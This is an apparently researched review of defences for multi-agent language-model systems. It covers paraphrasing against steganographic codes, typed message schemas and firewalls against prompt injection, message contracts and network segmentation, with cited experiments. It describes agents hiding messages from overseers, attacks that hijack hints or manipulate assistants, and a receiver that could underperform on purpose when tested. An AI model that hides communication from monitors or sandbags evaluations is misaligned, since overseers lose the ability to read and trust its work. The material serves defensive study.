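### What 3 bits per kilobyte adds up to

A rate this low sounds harmless for one message, but a team of agents sends many:

1,000 messages × 2 KB × 3 bits per KB = 6,000 bits

That is 750 bytes, enough for 23 encryption keys of 256 bits or 112 card numbers of 16 digits. At 6 bits per message, sending one card number would take 9 messages and sending one key would take 43. A one-terabyte model would take more than a trillion messages. Paraphrasing at this rate therefore protects a model's weights very well but does little to protect a password. Even a single bit may do harm if both agents already know what question it answers.

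At 3 bits per kilobyte, a paraphrased 2 KB note carries at most 6 bits of hidden information, less than the 10.66 bits that one of the tester's typed messages can hold. But the 10.66-bit limit applies to any possible code, while 3 bits per kilobyte is the most that any of six schemes achieved in 2023, and a better scheme could exceed it.

The rate is also an average, which can mislead. A scheme that carries 1.2 bits per answer may fail nineteen times and then deliver all 30 bits on the twentieth attempt. An operator protecting a short secret also needs to know how often a complete string gets through.

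### Signals in format, wording and meaning

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* separates codes by the kind of choice they rely on, which the 2023 experiment did not do. It uses an artificial loan office, where a model reads an application, writes a summary, and later accepts or rejects the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality, which the summary did not state, always determined the correct decision. Someone with only the financial facts could get about 70 percent of the decisions right.

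The researchers then trained the model to pass on the nationality through one of six hidden signals. Two were in the format of the summary, two in its wording and two in its meaning (what it claimed). Before the summaries were rewritten, all six signals led to the correct decision every time. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions after two paraphrasers had rewritten 1,000 summaries for each signal. The mild paraphraser was instructed to keep every detail, and the strong one to disrupt every possible hiding place while preserving the meaning.

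| Where the signal lay | No rewriting | Mild paraphraser | Strong paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 100, 100 | 100, 96 | 61, 74 |
| Wording | 100, 100 | 84, 50 | 38, 52 |
| Meaning | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 95, 100 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The signals in the meaning survived almost intact, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, some signals in format and wording also survived, although an ideal paraphraser would have removed them all. The mild paraphraser destroyed only one of the four. It mostly rearranged existing phrases, and 46 to 74 percent of the two-word sequences in its output also appeared in the original. In the strong paraphraser's output, 68 to 84 percent of the two-word sequences were new.

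The more thorough rewriting damaged the content more often. A model compared 600 originals with their rewrites and rated the content as preserved in 97 percent of cases for the mild paraphraser and 84 percent for the strong one. Some rewrites dropped exact sums or replaced them with vague phrases. One changed $18,742 in annual expenses to $18,742 a month, a twelvefold error.

These errors also favored approval. On 2,000 summaries without any hidden signal, the strong paraphraser raised the share of correct approvals from 71 to 74 percent but lowered the share of correct rejections from 67 to 59 percent. The reason for a rejection is often a precise figure, and vaguer text makes the applicant look better. Paraphrasing could cause the same problem in a test report by changing "3 of 41 tests fail" to "a few tests fail".

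Damage accumulates when a message is paraphrased several times on its way through a chain of agents. If each rewrite has a 16 percent chance of damaging the content, independently of the others, then 29 percent of messages are damaged after two rewrites and half after four. With the mild paraphraser, which has a 3 percent chance, about 11 percent are damaged after four. If a team sends everything through its planner, each message between coders would be paraphrased twice, unless the planner forwards the text unchanged.

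The signals in this experiment came from training on explicit examples. The researchers acknowledge that codes agents develop by themselves may be less regular and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also give a writer more choice about what to mention than the steps of a maths problem do. The results therefore show that paraphrasing can fail against simple signals, but not how often it would.

### Training a paraphraser to reveal hidden content

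An operator can also try to make hidden content readable instead of destroying it. The steganographic gap, which dates from February 2026, measures progress towards this. To calculate it, researchers have the intended receiver and an overseer of similar ability attempt the same task, with the message and without it:

gain = score with the message − score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − overseer's gain

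Suppose one coder's note raises the other coder's accuracy on a task from 50 to 90 percent, but raises the overseer's only from 50 to 60 percent. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the other coder's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the overseer missed three quarters of the benefit the note gave the other coder.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* uses this measure to train a paraphraser. In the test task, a model follows a coin through a series of flips and reports which side ends up on top. The researchers had trained the model to write its reasoning in a form that outsiders struggled to follow. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalised gap was 0.92, so the overseer gained only about 4 points from the same text.

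They then trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite the working. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalized it whenever its rewriting changed the first model's answer. Without the penalty, the paraphraser could have closed the gap by making the text useless to both the first model and the overseer. They trained a baseline paraphraser similarly, but without the reward for a small gap. Both paraphrasers learned to preserve the answer, but only the one trained with the full reward greatly increased what the overseer could use while keeping the text useful to the first model, and it almost eliminated the gap. The overseer could still make little use of the baseline's rewrites.

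This result is promising, but the task was very simple and had only two possible answers. Calculating the gap also requires running the receiver with and without the message, which the company could do for its own coders but not for the supplier's agent. The company would have to choose a task that depends on the hidden content. If the coders' notes concealed which faults to overlook and the company tested the coders on predicting delivery dates, the gap would be close to zero. A receiver that recognised the test could also underperform on purpose.

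Such a paraphraser still passes the content to the receiver, so it helps only if someone reads the clearer version and acts on it, which may be too late to protect confidential data.

The gap is also useful for checking ordinary paraphrasers. In the loan experiment, a fall in the receiver's accuracy could mean that the paraphraser had removed the signal or that it had damaged the facts. Comparing the receiver with an overseer that read the same rewrites helps to tell which. For one of the signals in the meaning, the strong paraphraser left the gap practically unchanged, at 28 points before rewriting and 30 after. For both signals in the wording, the gap fell below zero, so the receiver did worse than an overseer that had never learned the code.

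All these tests applied a paraphraser to codes that already existed. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting the messages of frontier agents cut recovery of hidden content from 98.8 to 45 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), but did not prevent new conventions from forming. A trial that introduces the paraphraser only at the end can therefore make it look more effective than it would be for agents that work with it from the start.

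### Paraphrasing inside a software team

Loan summaries and exam questions are single texts, but in a working team each message shapes the next piece of work, so a small loss of meaning can spread. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report an experiment with ChatDev, a system in which language-model agents take roles in a software company and write programs by talking to each other. The agents built five games under three conditions, ten times each. Each cell of the table gives three counts, for runs without paraphrasing, with context-free rewriting and with context-aware rewriting. The remaining runs were partial successes.

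| Game | Full passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Painter | 7, 0, 1 | 2, 6, 9 |
| WordExpand | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 5, 4 |
| MazeGenerator | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 5 |
| 2048 | 2, 2, 0 | 5, 6, 5 |
| Poker | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 10, 10 |
| All five games | 15, 4, 3 | 16, 30, 33 |

Full passes fell from 15 of 50 to 4 with context-free rewriting and 3 with context-aware rewriting, while failures roughly doubled. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that covert channels persisted despite the rewriting, and conclude that simple paraphrasing is not an acceptable trade-off in realistic settings.

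With fifty runs per condition, the overall fall in passes is unlikely to be pure chance. If the runs were independent, a rough 95 percent range for the drop with context-free rewriting would be 7 to 37 percentage points, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain. The result also depends heavily on one game, Painter, which accounts for 7 of the 15 passes without paraphrasing. Leaving it out gives totals of 8, 4 and 2 passes out of 40, and the difference between 8 and 4 could easily be luck. The failure counts depend less on Painter, since there are still 14 failures without paraphrasing and 24 with either kind when it is excluded.

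The experiment gives no reason to prefer one paraphraser to the other, because the difference between 4 passes and 3 is negligible. In principle the context-aware version should serve a team better, since it can take the message's purpose into account. But a developer's message often contains a detail that matters only two steps later, and a model told to drop whatever is irrelevant to the current request may remove it.

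Software is hard to paraphrase because much of it has no synonyms. If a coder names a function refund_total and the paraphraser calls it total_refund, a reader will understand but the program will stop working. If one word of an error message changes, a reader may no longer be able to use it to find the right line of code. Even where a program allows alternatives, choosing between them takes expertise. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two successive function calls. The program may depend on their order, or the order may be arbitrary and could hold a hidden signal, and a paraphraser can't tell which without understanding the whole program.

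An operator could forbid the paraphraser to change names, commands and code, as the instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* do. This would probably prevent many failures, but it would also exempt those parts from the defence. If a coder has 16 equally sensible names for a function, copying the chosen name exactly preserves 4 bits of information, more than the 3 bits that Roger and Greenblatt measured for a whole kilobyte of rewritten text. They suggest giving the sender fewer choices, for example with coding standards that fix optional details such as the order of calls, and with an evaluator that penalises unusual choices. The paraphraser then needs to change less.

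### The price of rewriting by task

Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to cause negligible loss wherever a large model mainly contributes insights that a reader can follow. They named programming, planning, maths, medicine and law as likely examples, and expected poetry and prose editing for style to suffer. Their maths results fit this expectation, but the ChatDev results contradict it for programming. Roger and Greenblatt had also warned that code might be harder to paraphrase than the texts they tested.

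The exact percentages from these studies are not comparable, because one judge rated the appearance of answers, another checked facts in summaries, and the ChatDev result depended on whether the team produced a working game. The pattern still makes sense, because an explanation in plain language can lose a phrase and remain useful, while a loan summary depends on a handful of figures and a program can fail because of one character. In the refund project, an operator might reasonably paraphrase the planner's discussion of what customers want, but not the code or the test output.

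Paraphrasing also takes time and computing power. According to Roger and Greenblatt, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output in October 2023 added only 5 percent to the price but 50 percent to the delay. GPT-3.5-Turbo was far cheaper than GPT-4 but only twice as fast, and it had to write out the whole text again. Prices and speeds have changed since then, but the percentage increase in price still depends on how much cheaper the paraphraser is, and the percentage increase in delay on how much faster it writes.

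The relative delay is smaller if the agents spend most of their time on other work. Suppose an agent runs programs and reads files for 160 seconds and then writes a message in 20. A paraphraser that writes twice as fast as the agent adds 10 seconds, or less than 6 percent. Several copies of the paraphraser can process simultaneous messages in parallel, which avoids a queue but doesn't reduce the total computation. The context-aware version needs somewhat more computation because it reads the request as well as the reply, and a separate check for lost facts adds another model call.

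Paraphrasing can add far more cost through failed runs than through the extra calls to the paraphraser. The ChatDev agents averaged 3.3 runs per fully working game without paraphrasing, 12.5 with context-free rewriting and 16.7 with context-aware rewriting. If the paraphraser added 5 percent to the cost of each run and runs otherwise cost the same, a working game would cost about four times as much with context-free rewriting and five times as much with context-aware rewriting.

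## Experiments on typed message formats

A good paraphrase preserves a message's meaning, including any injected instructions. An operator more worried about injected instructions than hidden codes can ban free-form text and let agents exchange only typed messages. Researchers have built agents that work this way and measured how many attacks still succeed and how many tasks fail because the agents can no longer explain themselves.

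### Numbers and choices instead of text

The easiest case is a system whose agents all belong to one operator. In 2023 the developer Simon Willison proposed splitting such a system into a quarantined agent, which reads untrusted text but can't take consequential actions, and a privileged agent, which acts but never reads that text. The quarantined agent can still write for the user. If it summarises an email, the privileged agent forwards the summary without reading it.

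Sealed envelopes don't help when the privileged agent has to base a decision on the contents. To repair a program, for example, it has to know what is wrong. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined agent pass on four kinds of value: whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. One message can combine several values, but lists have to be short, because a long list of numbers could encode text. Messages in the other direction are unrestricted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* had already suggested passing on yes/no values and listed choices, but only in a side note and without testing the idea.

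Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a typed one. The first agent buys products in a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million items. In the attack, one customer review of the right product ends with an instruction to leave the page. In the typed version, the quarantined agent reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the number of reviews and the median of each score. A poisoned review can at worst distort its own two scores, and one wrong score among many hardly moves a median. The privileged agent still reads the rest of the page as ordinary text, so this version protects against malicious reviewers but not against a malicious seller.

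The second agent arranges meetings by email and has access to its user's calendar. The attacker is the person emailing it, who asks for the calendar's private contents. The quarantined agent reduces the emails to a list of time slots from a fixed set, and the privileged agent compares these with the calendar. A description of the meeting travels in a sealed envelope and ends up in the calendar as text. An agent that later read the calendar would read that text too, unless the designer also kept it sealed there.

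Fixing bugs needs a much larger schema. The quarantined agent reads a bug report, explores the program and fills in a form with these fields:

- the kind of bug, from a list of about 50
- the expected size of the repair, from three options
- the places in the program that matter, each with a file number, a first and last line, and a role such as "suspected to contain the bug"

A planner agent that has seen only this form writes three repair plans in plain language. A judge that has read the bug report picks the best one, but may return only the plan's number. The privileged agent then carries out the plan on a clean copy of the program.

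The table gives the results in percent, with the ordinary version first and the typed version second.

| Task | Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8, 22.4 | 31.7, 0 |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0, 91.0 | 63.0, 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3, 45.0 | 98.9, 0 |

The gains in the first two tasks are negligible, with three more purchases out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100. In bug fixing, the typed agent repaired 81 of 180 programs instead of 123, about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of the prose in real bug reports. A meeting time fits into a field, but a bug report may explain what the program should have done, which a category and some line numbers leave out.

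The zeros follow from the design, and the researchers ran the attacks only to confirm them. The zeros apply only to injected instructions, because Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead an agent with false information. A malicious report could still get the quarantined agent to mark a working login check as the suspected bug, and the privileged agent would then start work on that check.

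### A hotel offer from someone else's agent

In these three designs, the operator controls the agent that fills in the form. In the software example, the supplier's agent can write anything, so the company has to convert the messages itself. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this situation, in which a user's assistant deals with an agent working for a travel company, an estate agent or an insurer.

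Their schema has three parts:

schema = (K, V, T)

K is the set of permitted keys, or field names. V gives the permitted values for each key that has a fixed list, such as "standard", "deluxe" or "suite" for a room. T gives the type for every other key, such as a whole number, a decimal or a date. Some fields combine types in a set pattern, such as "date to date". A few have to accept text, because nobody can list every hotel name in advance. The format has no field for general remarks or requests.

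One of the paper's examples is an offer for a trip to Berlin from 15 to 18 March. The outside agent recommends the Marriott at Potsdamer Platz, a four-star hotel in the centre with a great spa, at €145 a night including breakfast. It then remarks that the traveller works in tech and asks for the employer's name, because a corporate rate might save 15 to 20 percent. It also asks about the usual travel budget. The message passes through three stages:

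1. **Conversion.** A model reads the message and the schema and writes a list of fields. It records the dates, the stars, the price and the breakfast correctly, but also invents fields for the employer's name, for a note about corporate rates and for the promised savings.
2. **Checking.** An ordinary program compares each field with the schema. The price is a decimal and four stars lie within the permitted range of one to five, so both stay. The program deletes the three invented fields because their keys are not in K. The question about the budget survives as a bare "yes" in a field that the schema provides for it.
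3. **Replacement of names.** The program swaps the hotel's name for the label "hotel_1" and remembers which name belongs to it.

The assistant receives only the result. If it asks to book hotel_1, the program replaces that label with the real name before the reply goes out. An attacker gains nothing by disguising an instruction as a hotel name, because the assistant reads only the label.

Stage 1 uses a model because people and agents can write a date or a price in too many ways for a fixed set of rules to handle. An attacker may well fool this model, but the model's output still has to pass the program in stage 2. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore call their guarantee structural, meaning that it doesn't depend on any model recognising an attack.

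This converter is one of two firewalls. The other sits between the assistant and the user's personal data, and it removes details or makes them less precise before passing the data on. It changes a street address in Paris to "departing from Paris area", replaces two medical appointments with two dates on which the traveller isn't available, and removes the passport number. A model applies the rules for these changes, so this firewall has no program to catch its mistakes. But the model receives only the data and the rules, never the outside agent's messages, so an attacker has no direct way to influence it.

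### The ConVerse test

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on ConVerse, a benchmark that two of them helped create. It contains 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance, with 12 fictional users. In a privacy attack, the outside agent tries to obtain personal data that the task doesn't call for. In a security attack, it tries to manipulate the assistant, for example into going over budget, deleting existing plans or sending an email the user never authorised. The outside agent also does its proper job, so most of the conversation looks normal.

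The same model played the assistant, the outside agent and the user's data system in each run, so that neither side had the better model. GPT-5 judged the outcomes against criteria written beforehand. When GPT-5 also played every role, the firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84.7 to 10.2 percent across the three domains, and that of security attacks from 60.4 to 3.4 percent.

Only travel planning has results for all four models. Each cell gives the percentage without firewalls, then with them. The last column shows how many required parts of the trip, such as transport and accommodation, the final plan covered during privacy attacks.

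| Model | Privacy attacks | Security attacks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8, 7.3 | 4.4, 1.1 | 95.2, 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2, 9.2 | 32.6, 2.3 | 90.5, 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6, 8.1 | 19.0, 1.2 | 83.1, 96.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.5, 7.8 | 55.3, 3.3 | 96.6, 95.6 |

The four models' privacy rates range from 28 to 89 percent without firewalls and from 7 to 10 percent with them. This fits the claim that the protection comes from the channel and not from the model, and it makes the result more likely to hold for the newer models that have replaced these four.

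The effect on performance is mixed. With the firewalls, Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 13 points more of the trip, while Gemini 2.5 Pro covered almost 4 points less. The margins of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, so its loss could be chance. GPT-5 had a clearer loss. Across all three domains, its coverage under privacy attacks fell from 96.6 to 91.5 percent, although the judge rated its plans slightly higher. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that cleaner messages help an assistant concentrate. That may be true, but all these runs took place under attack, which favours the firewalls because they are compared with an unprotected assistant that an attacker has distracted. A company whose partners are mostly honest would want to know how the firewalls affect performance in ordinary conversations.

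Testing each firewall separately shows what it contributes. These are the success rates in percent against GPT-5 in travel planning:

| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 55.3 |
| Data firewall only | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| Converter only | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| Both | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The converter provides nearly all the protection against manipulation. The rise from 1.1 to 3.3 percent when the data firewall is added amounts to about two attacks and means little. More surprisingly, the converter alone also prevented more privacy leaks than the firewall designed to prevent them. An outside agent has to ask for a list of prescriptions to get one, and the travel schema has no field for such a question. The data firewall is still needed for information the assistant would volunteer.

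Making data vaguer also worked much better than simply passing or blocking it. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted AirGapAgent, a 2024 defence that passes each item of personal data either whole or not at all. Of the travel privacy attacks against two of the users, 67.3 percent succeeded against this version and 5.5 percent against the two firewalls. The gap is large because a trip requires some personal data, which AirGapAgent passes in full detail.

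These rates may understate what a determined attacker could do. The outside agent in ConVerse has instructions to drop an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists, and Abdelnabi and colleagues report no attacks tailored to the firewalls.

### What passes the check

They examined every attack that still succeeded. In most of the privacy failures, the assistant gave the right kind of information in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. About three quarters of the security failures were sales of things the user hadn't asked for, mostly in insurance. An unnecessary add-on is a valid entry in a field for add-ons, so the checking program can't detect that it serves the insurer more than the customer. The assistant has to judge this itself.

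Plain lies pass in the same way, since a price of €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris is a valid decimal. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that their converter may make such a lie harder to spot, because it strips out the pushy language that could have made the assistant suspicious. They liken the problem to ordinary fraud, which markets limit through booking confirmations, reputation and legal liability, and suggest checking prices against a trusted source. In the software example, the supplier's agent could report a refund fee of zero when the real fee is 2 percent. Whether the claim arrived as a number or a paragraph, the planner would need a contract or a test payment to check it.

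A typed format drops any fact that has no field in the schema. The assistant doesn't receive the detail about the Berlin hotel's spa, which matters little. But if the outside agent had warned that the hotel's lift would be out of order that week, and the schema had no field for this, an assistant booking for a wheelchair user would never learn of it, and the outside agent would have no sign that its warning had failed to arrive. The loss is likely to be worst for unusual facts, because a schema covers what its designer expected agents to discuss.

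A larger schema reduces this risk but takes more work and gives attackers more options. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on a separate set of 52 bugs before settling on their bug-fixing form. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model draft their schemas from past conversations, which produced 112 to 217 keys per domain. They gave the model only honest conversations so that it wouldn't add fields that help only attackers. Rules drawn from two fictional users protected two others almost as well, with 9.1 percent of privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeding instead of 6.4 percent.

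Each new domain still needs its own schema and honest conversations to learn from, which a company won't have on the first day. Travel, property and insurance are also favourable cases, because most of what people say about them fits into lists and numbers. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect programming and open-ended collaboration to need many more text fields, and replacing all of that text with labels would leave the receiving agent with little to work with.

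### Limits that stay with a message

Checking a message at the border doesn't control what happens to it afterwards. If the planner legitimately learns that a customer's payment failed, it can copy this into a shared file where every other agent will find it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, attach conditions to each message that continue to apply after delivery. The initials stand for Minimum-Necessary Communication. Each message carries a contract:

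c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

Here p is the purpose, r the recipient, F the set of permitted fields, ℓ the lifetime, φ the places the message may go next, including logs, and μ whether an agent may store it in memory. A program called a reference monitor checks the contract whenever an agent forwards, logs, stores or retrieves the message. Anything an agent derives from the message inherits the contract and may tighten but never loosen it.

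The system also selects what to send. In one example, an agent knows when a person is free and why they are busy at other times, but the coordinator needs only a meeting time. The application prepares several messages, ranging from a full explanation to a single time slot. The system rejects any that break the contract or don't let the coordinator do its job, then sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk. It can therefore choose the "minimum necessary" message only from those the developer thought to include.

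Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios with each of three small models. They measured leakage by having attackers guess a private fact, first from the public result alone and then from both the result and the agents' internal traffic. With unrestricted sharing, the traffic improved the best attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points. With the basic version of Minimum-Necessary Communication, the improvement was 3.5 points, and the task success rate rose from 37.3 to 56.7 percent.

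Most of this privacy gain comes from sending less. A comparison version that sent equally short messages without enforcing any contract also limited the improvement to 3.5 points. The contracts make a difference after a message arrives. Xu and colleagues held the content fixed and tried forbidden uses, such as forwarding a message or retrieving it after it had expired. Of these attempts, 99.9 percent succeeded against a defence that only rewrites text and 0.4 percent succeeded against the contracts. The first figure is unsurprising, since a rewriter cannot stop later copying, but it shows that careful wording gives little protection once the message is delivered.

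The higher task success is harder to interpret, because the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and models of that size may simply cope better with short messages. In a separate test of 400 cases in which the task depended on private evidence, the contracts instead lowered task success, from 86.5 percent with unrestricted sharing to 68.4 percent, but they also cut forbidden disclosures from 58.4 to 4.2 percent. Passing the hardest cases to a trusted intermediary, which did the private part of the work and returned only the result, raised success to 80.4 percent.

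A monitor can also enforce the contract only where it runs. The company could run one for its planner, coders and tester, but once a fact reaches the supplier's machines, the company can only ask the supplier to follow the contract.

### Letting some text back in

The typed bug-fixing agent had lost a third of its repairs. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of its designers, tried to recover them in *Twin Agent* by replacing the form with short free-text hints. An Explore Agent reads the bug report, and a Safe Agent repairs the program without seeing the report. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. The Explore Agent doesn't have to summarise the whole report, since the Safe Agent needs only what it is missing at that moment.

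The design relies on the observation that attackers can still manipulate recent models but tend to need a long text to do it. A separate model also screens each hint and blocks suspicious ones, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints only as background information.

The Safe Agent repaired 62.5 percent of 232 bugs with the hints and none without any communication. An unprotected agent that read the reports itself repaired 61.2 percent. The standard attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent 97 percent of the time and never against the pair. Jacob and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 and bugs from the same collection, though not exactly the same selection. Their form lowered the repair rate by 23 percentage points, whereas the hints did not measurably lower it.

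The results are less even on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use office, chat, travel and banking tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62.9 percent of tasks with hints of up to 200 characters and 61.9 percent without protection. With the hints, its completion rate on the chat tasks fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent, but gains in the other three settings offset this. CaMeL, an older defence that fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, completed 30.9 percent of tasks overall.

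Allowing free text also removes the guarantee. A 100-character hint can hold more than 600 bits, about 60 times as much as the tester's typed message, and the Safe Agent receives hints repeatedly. Hu and colleagues therefore used their knowledge of the design to build a stronger attack. As they had expected, it took complete control of the Explore Agent's hints, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 runs, or 4.7 percent. When they repeated those 11 runs five times each, the attack never worked again, which suggests that chance played a large part. However, an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 malicious bug reports succeeds would be 62 percent.

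Longer hints led to more repairs but also more successful attacks, so a tighter length limit gives up some repairs to prevent some attacks. The pair also costs about twice as much to run as a single agent. For a company whose coders can alter a payment system, a small but real chance of failure may be worse than losing a third of the repairs, particularly if people can handle the bugs the typed agent fails to fix.

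### Whether forms make models reason worse

The bug-fixing agent might instead have lost those repairs because models reason less well when they have to fill in a form. Earlier studies had found that fixed formats helped with classification and shortened the output, as *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) recounts. In 2024, however, Tam and colleagues reported that such formats hurt performance on mathematics and on tasks like keeping track of shuffled objects. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the loss they found at 10 to 30 percent and attributes it to the order of the fields, since a model may have to enter its answer before it has finished working it out.

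Newer measurements suggest that the harm is real but depends on the model and the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic, and some also on writing. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy averaged 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the instructions asked for a format, and 55.7 percent when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for a format, so an operator who asked for one without enforcing it would avoid little of the loss.

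Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed almost as well or even better when the instructions asked for a format. Enforcing a format with software can still reduce performance when the notation is unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 percentage points when software forced it to write in XML, which marks each field with tags, but not when it had to use the more common JSON.

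*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found large losses with a long JSON form, which seems to contradict this, but none for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a short form. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Haiku's score fell from 88.7 percent in free text to 52.5 percent with the long form, which asked for its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and each step with a check. Almost half of the answers hit the length limit before they were complete, and with four times the space the score recovered to 84 percent. The short form had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, which is close to what Lee and colleagues used. GPT-4o mini, an older model, fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent on the long form without running out of space, so the length limit doesn't fully explain the losses.

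The long form hurt stronger models less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with or without it, although two later repetitions in a related test gave only 60 and 63 percent. Fan attributes these lower scores to changes in the commercial service, which outsiders can't check. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on mathematics competition problems, a difference small enough to be chance. Fan also cites a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

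In all of these tests, a single model answered exam questions, so they bear only indirectly on agents that send each other forms. Still, they make it less likely that form-filling explains the failed repairs. GPT-5.2 is also a strong reasoning model, and in the typed version it explored the program before filling in a fairly compact form. Missing information is the more plausible cause, because the repairing agent in Hu and colleagues' experiments repaired nothing without any communication, which shows how heavily such repairs depend on what it learns from the bug report.

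Both groups of measurements also suggest that weaker models should reason first and fill in the form afterwards. For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues found that doing this in two separate steps significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, but required a second model call and roughly twice the text. Fan recovered 80 to 87 percent of the loss in two of the weaker models by having them reason before formatting. This separation suits a typed channel because it keeps the reasoning out of the message. The short forms in these experiments include a field for the model's reasoning, which in a message between agents would be free text that could carry injected orders or hidden codes. If the tester instead works through a failed test in its own notes and sends only the test number, the result and the error code, it can reason at any length without the planner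 reading any of it.

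## Simulations of dividing an agent network

Segmentation limits which agents a message can reach, while typed formats limit only what it can contain. Researchers mostly study segmentation by planting an error in a small network of agents and counting how many other agents repeat it.

### Three ways to connect five agents

Operators can draw a network as a graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow for each directed link. An arrow from the planner to a coder means the coder reads what the planner writes, and a two-way link counts as two arrows. If all five agents in the software example can write to each other, the network is complete and has 5 × 4 = 20 directed links. A two-way star with the planner at its centre has 8 links. A one-way chain from the supplier's agent through the planner and the two coders to the tester has 4 links.

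For each starting position, the table shows how many other agents a bad message can reach and how many steps it takes to reach the last one.

| Where the message starts | Chain | Star | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent | 4 agents, 4 steps | 4 agents, 2 steps | 4 agents, 1 step |
| Planner | 3 agents, 3 steps | 4 agents, 1 step | 4 agents, 1 step |
| First coder | 2 agents, 2 steps | 4 agents, 2 steps | 4 agents, 1 step |
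| Second coder | 1 agent, 1 step | 4 agents, 2 steps | 4 agents, 1 step |
| Tester | None | 4 agents, 2 steps | 4 agents, 1 step |

The star has fewer than half the links of the complete network. A bad message can still reach every agent, but it has to pass through the planner, which may stop it. If each link passes on a bad message half the time, a bad message from the supplier's agent reaches the tester 25 percent of the time in the star (0.5²) and about 6 percent of the time in the chain (0.5⁴).

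Only the chain makes some agents completely unreachable. But the tester at the end of the chain can't tell the coders that a test failed, so a chain suits only work that never has to be sent back for repair.

These counts cover only messages. A folder shared by all five agents would make any of these networks complete. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists network structure, routing rules and shared memory as the factors that determine how fast a compromise spreads.

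### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model from the study of epidemics. They follow a single false claim and give each agent i a probability s_i(t) of having adopted it by round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

Here a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. The transmission rate β is the chance that a single neighbour that holds the claim convinces agent i to adopt it in a given round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking it against evidence. The first part of the formula covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The second part covers agents that don't hold it yet, and the product is the chance that no neighbour convinces them.

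In this model, repeated exposure makes an agent much more likely to accept a claim. With β = 0.5, one neighbour that holds the claim convinces an agent half the time, but four such neighbours convince it 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 percent of the time.

While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

β · ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the table of links, roughly the number of links per agent through which an error can keep circulating. It is 4 for the complete network of five, 2 for the star and 0 for the chain. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the claim would grow in the complete network, since 0.4 is more than 0.3, and die out in the star, since 0.2 is less.

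For a chain, ρ(A) = 0, so the condition predicts that any error eventually dies out if agents recover at all, because no agent receives its own error back. The error can still pass through every agent once before it dies out, which is enough to spoil the work. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

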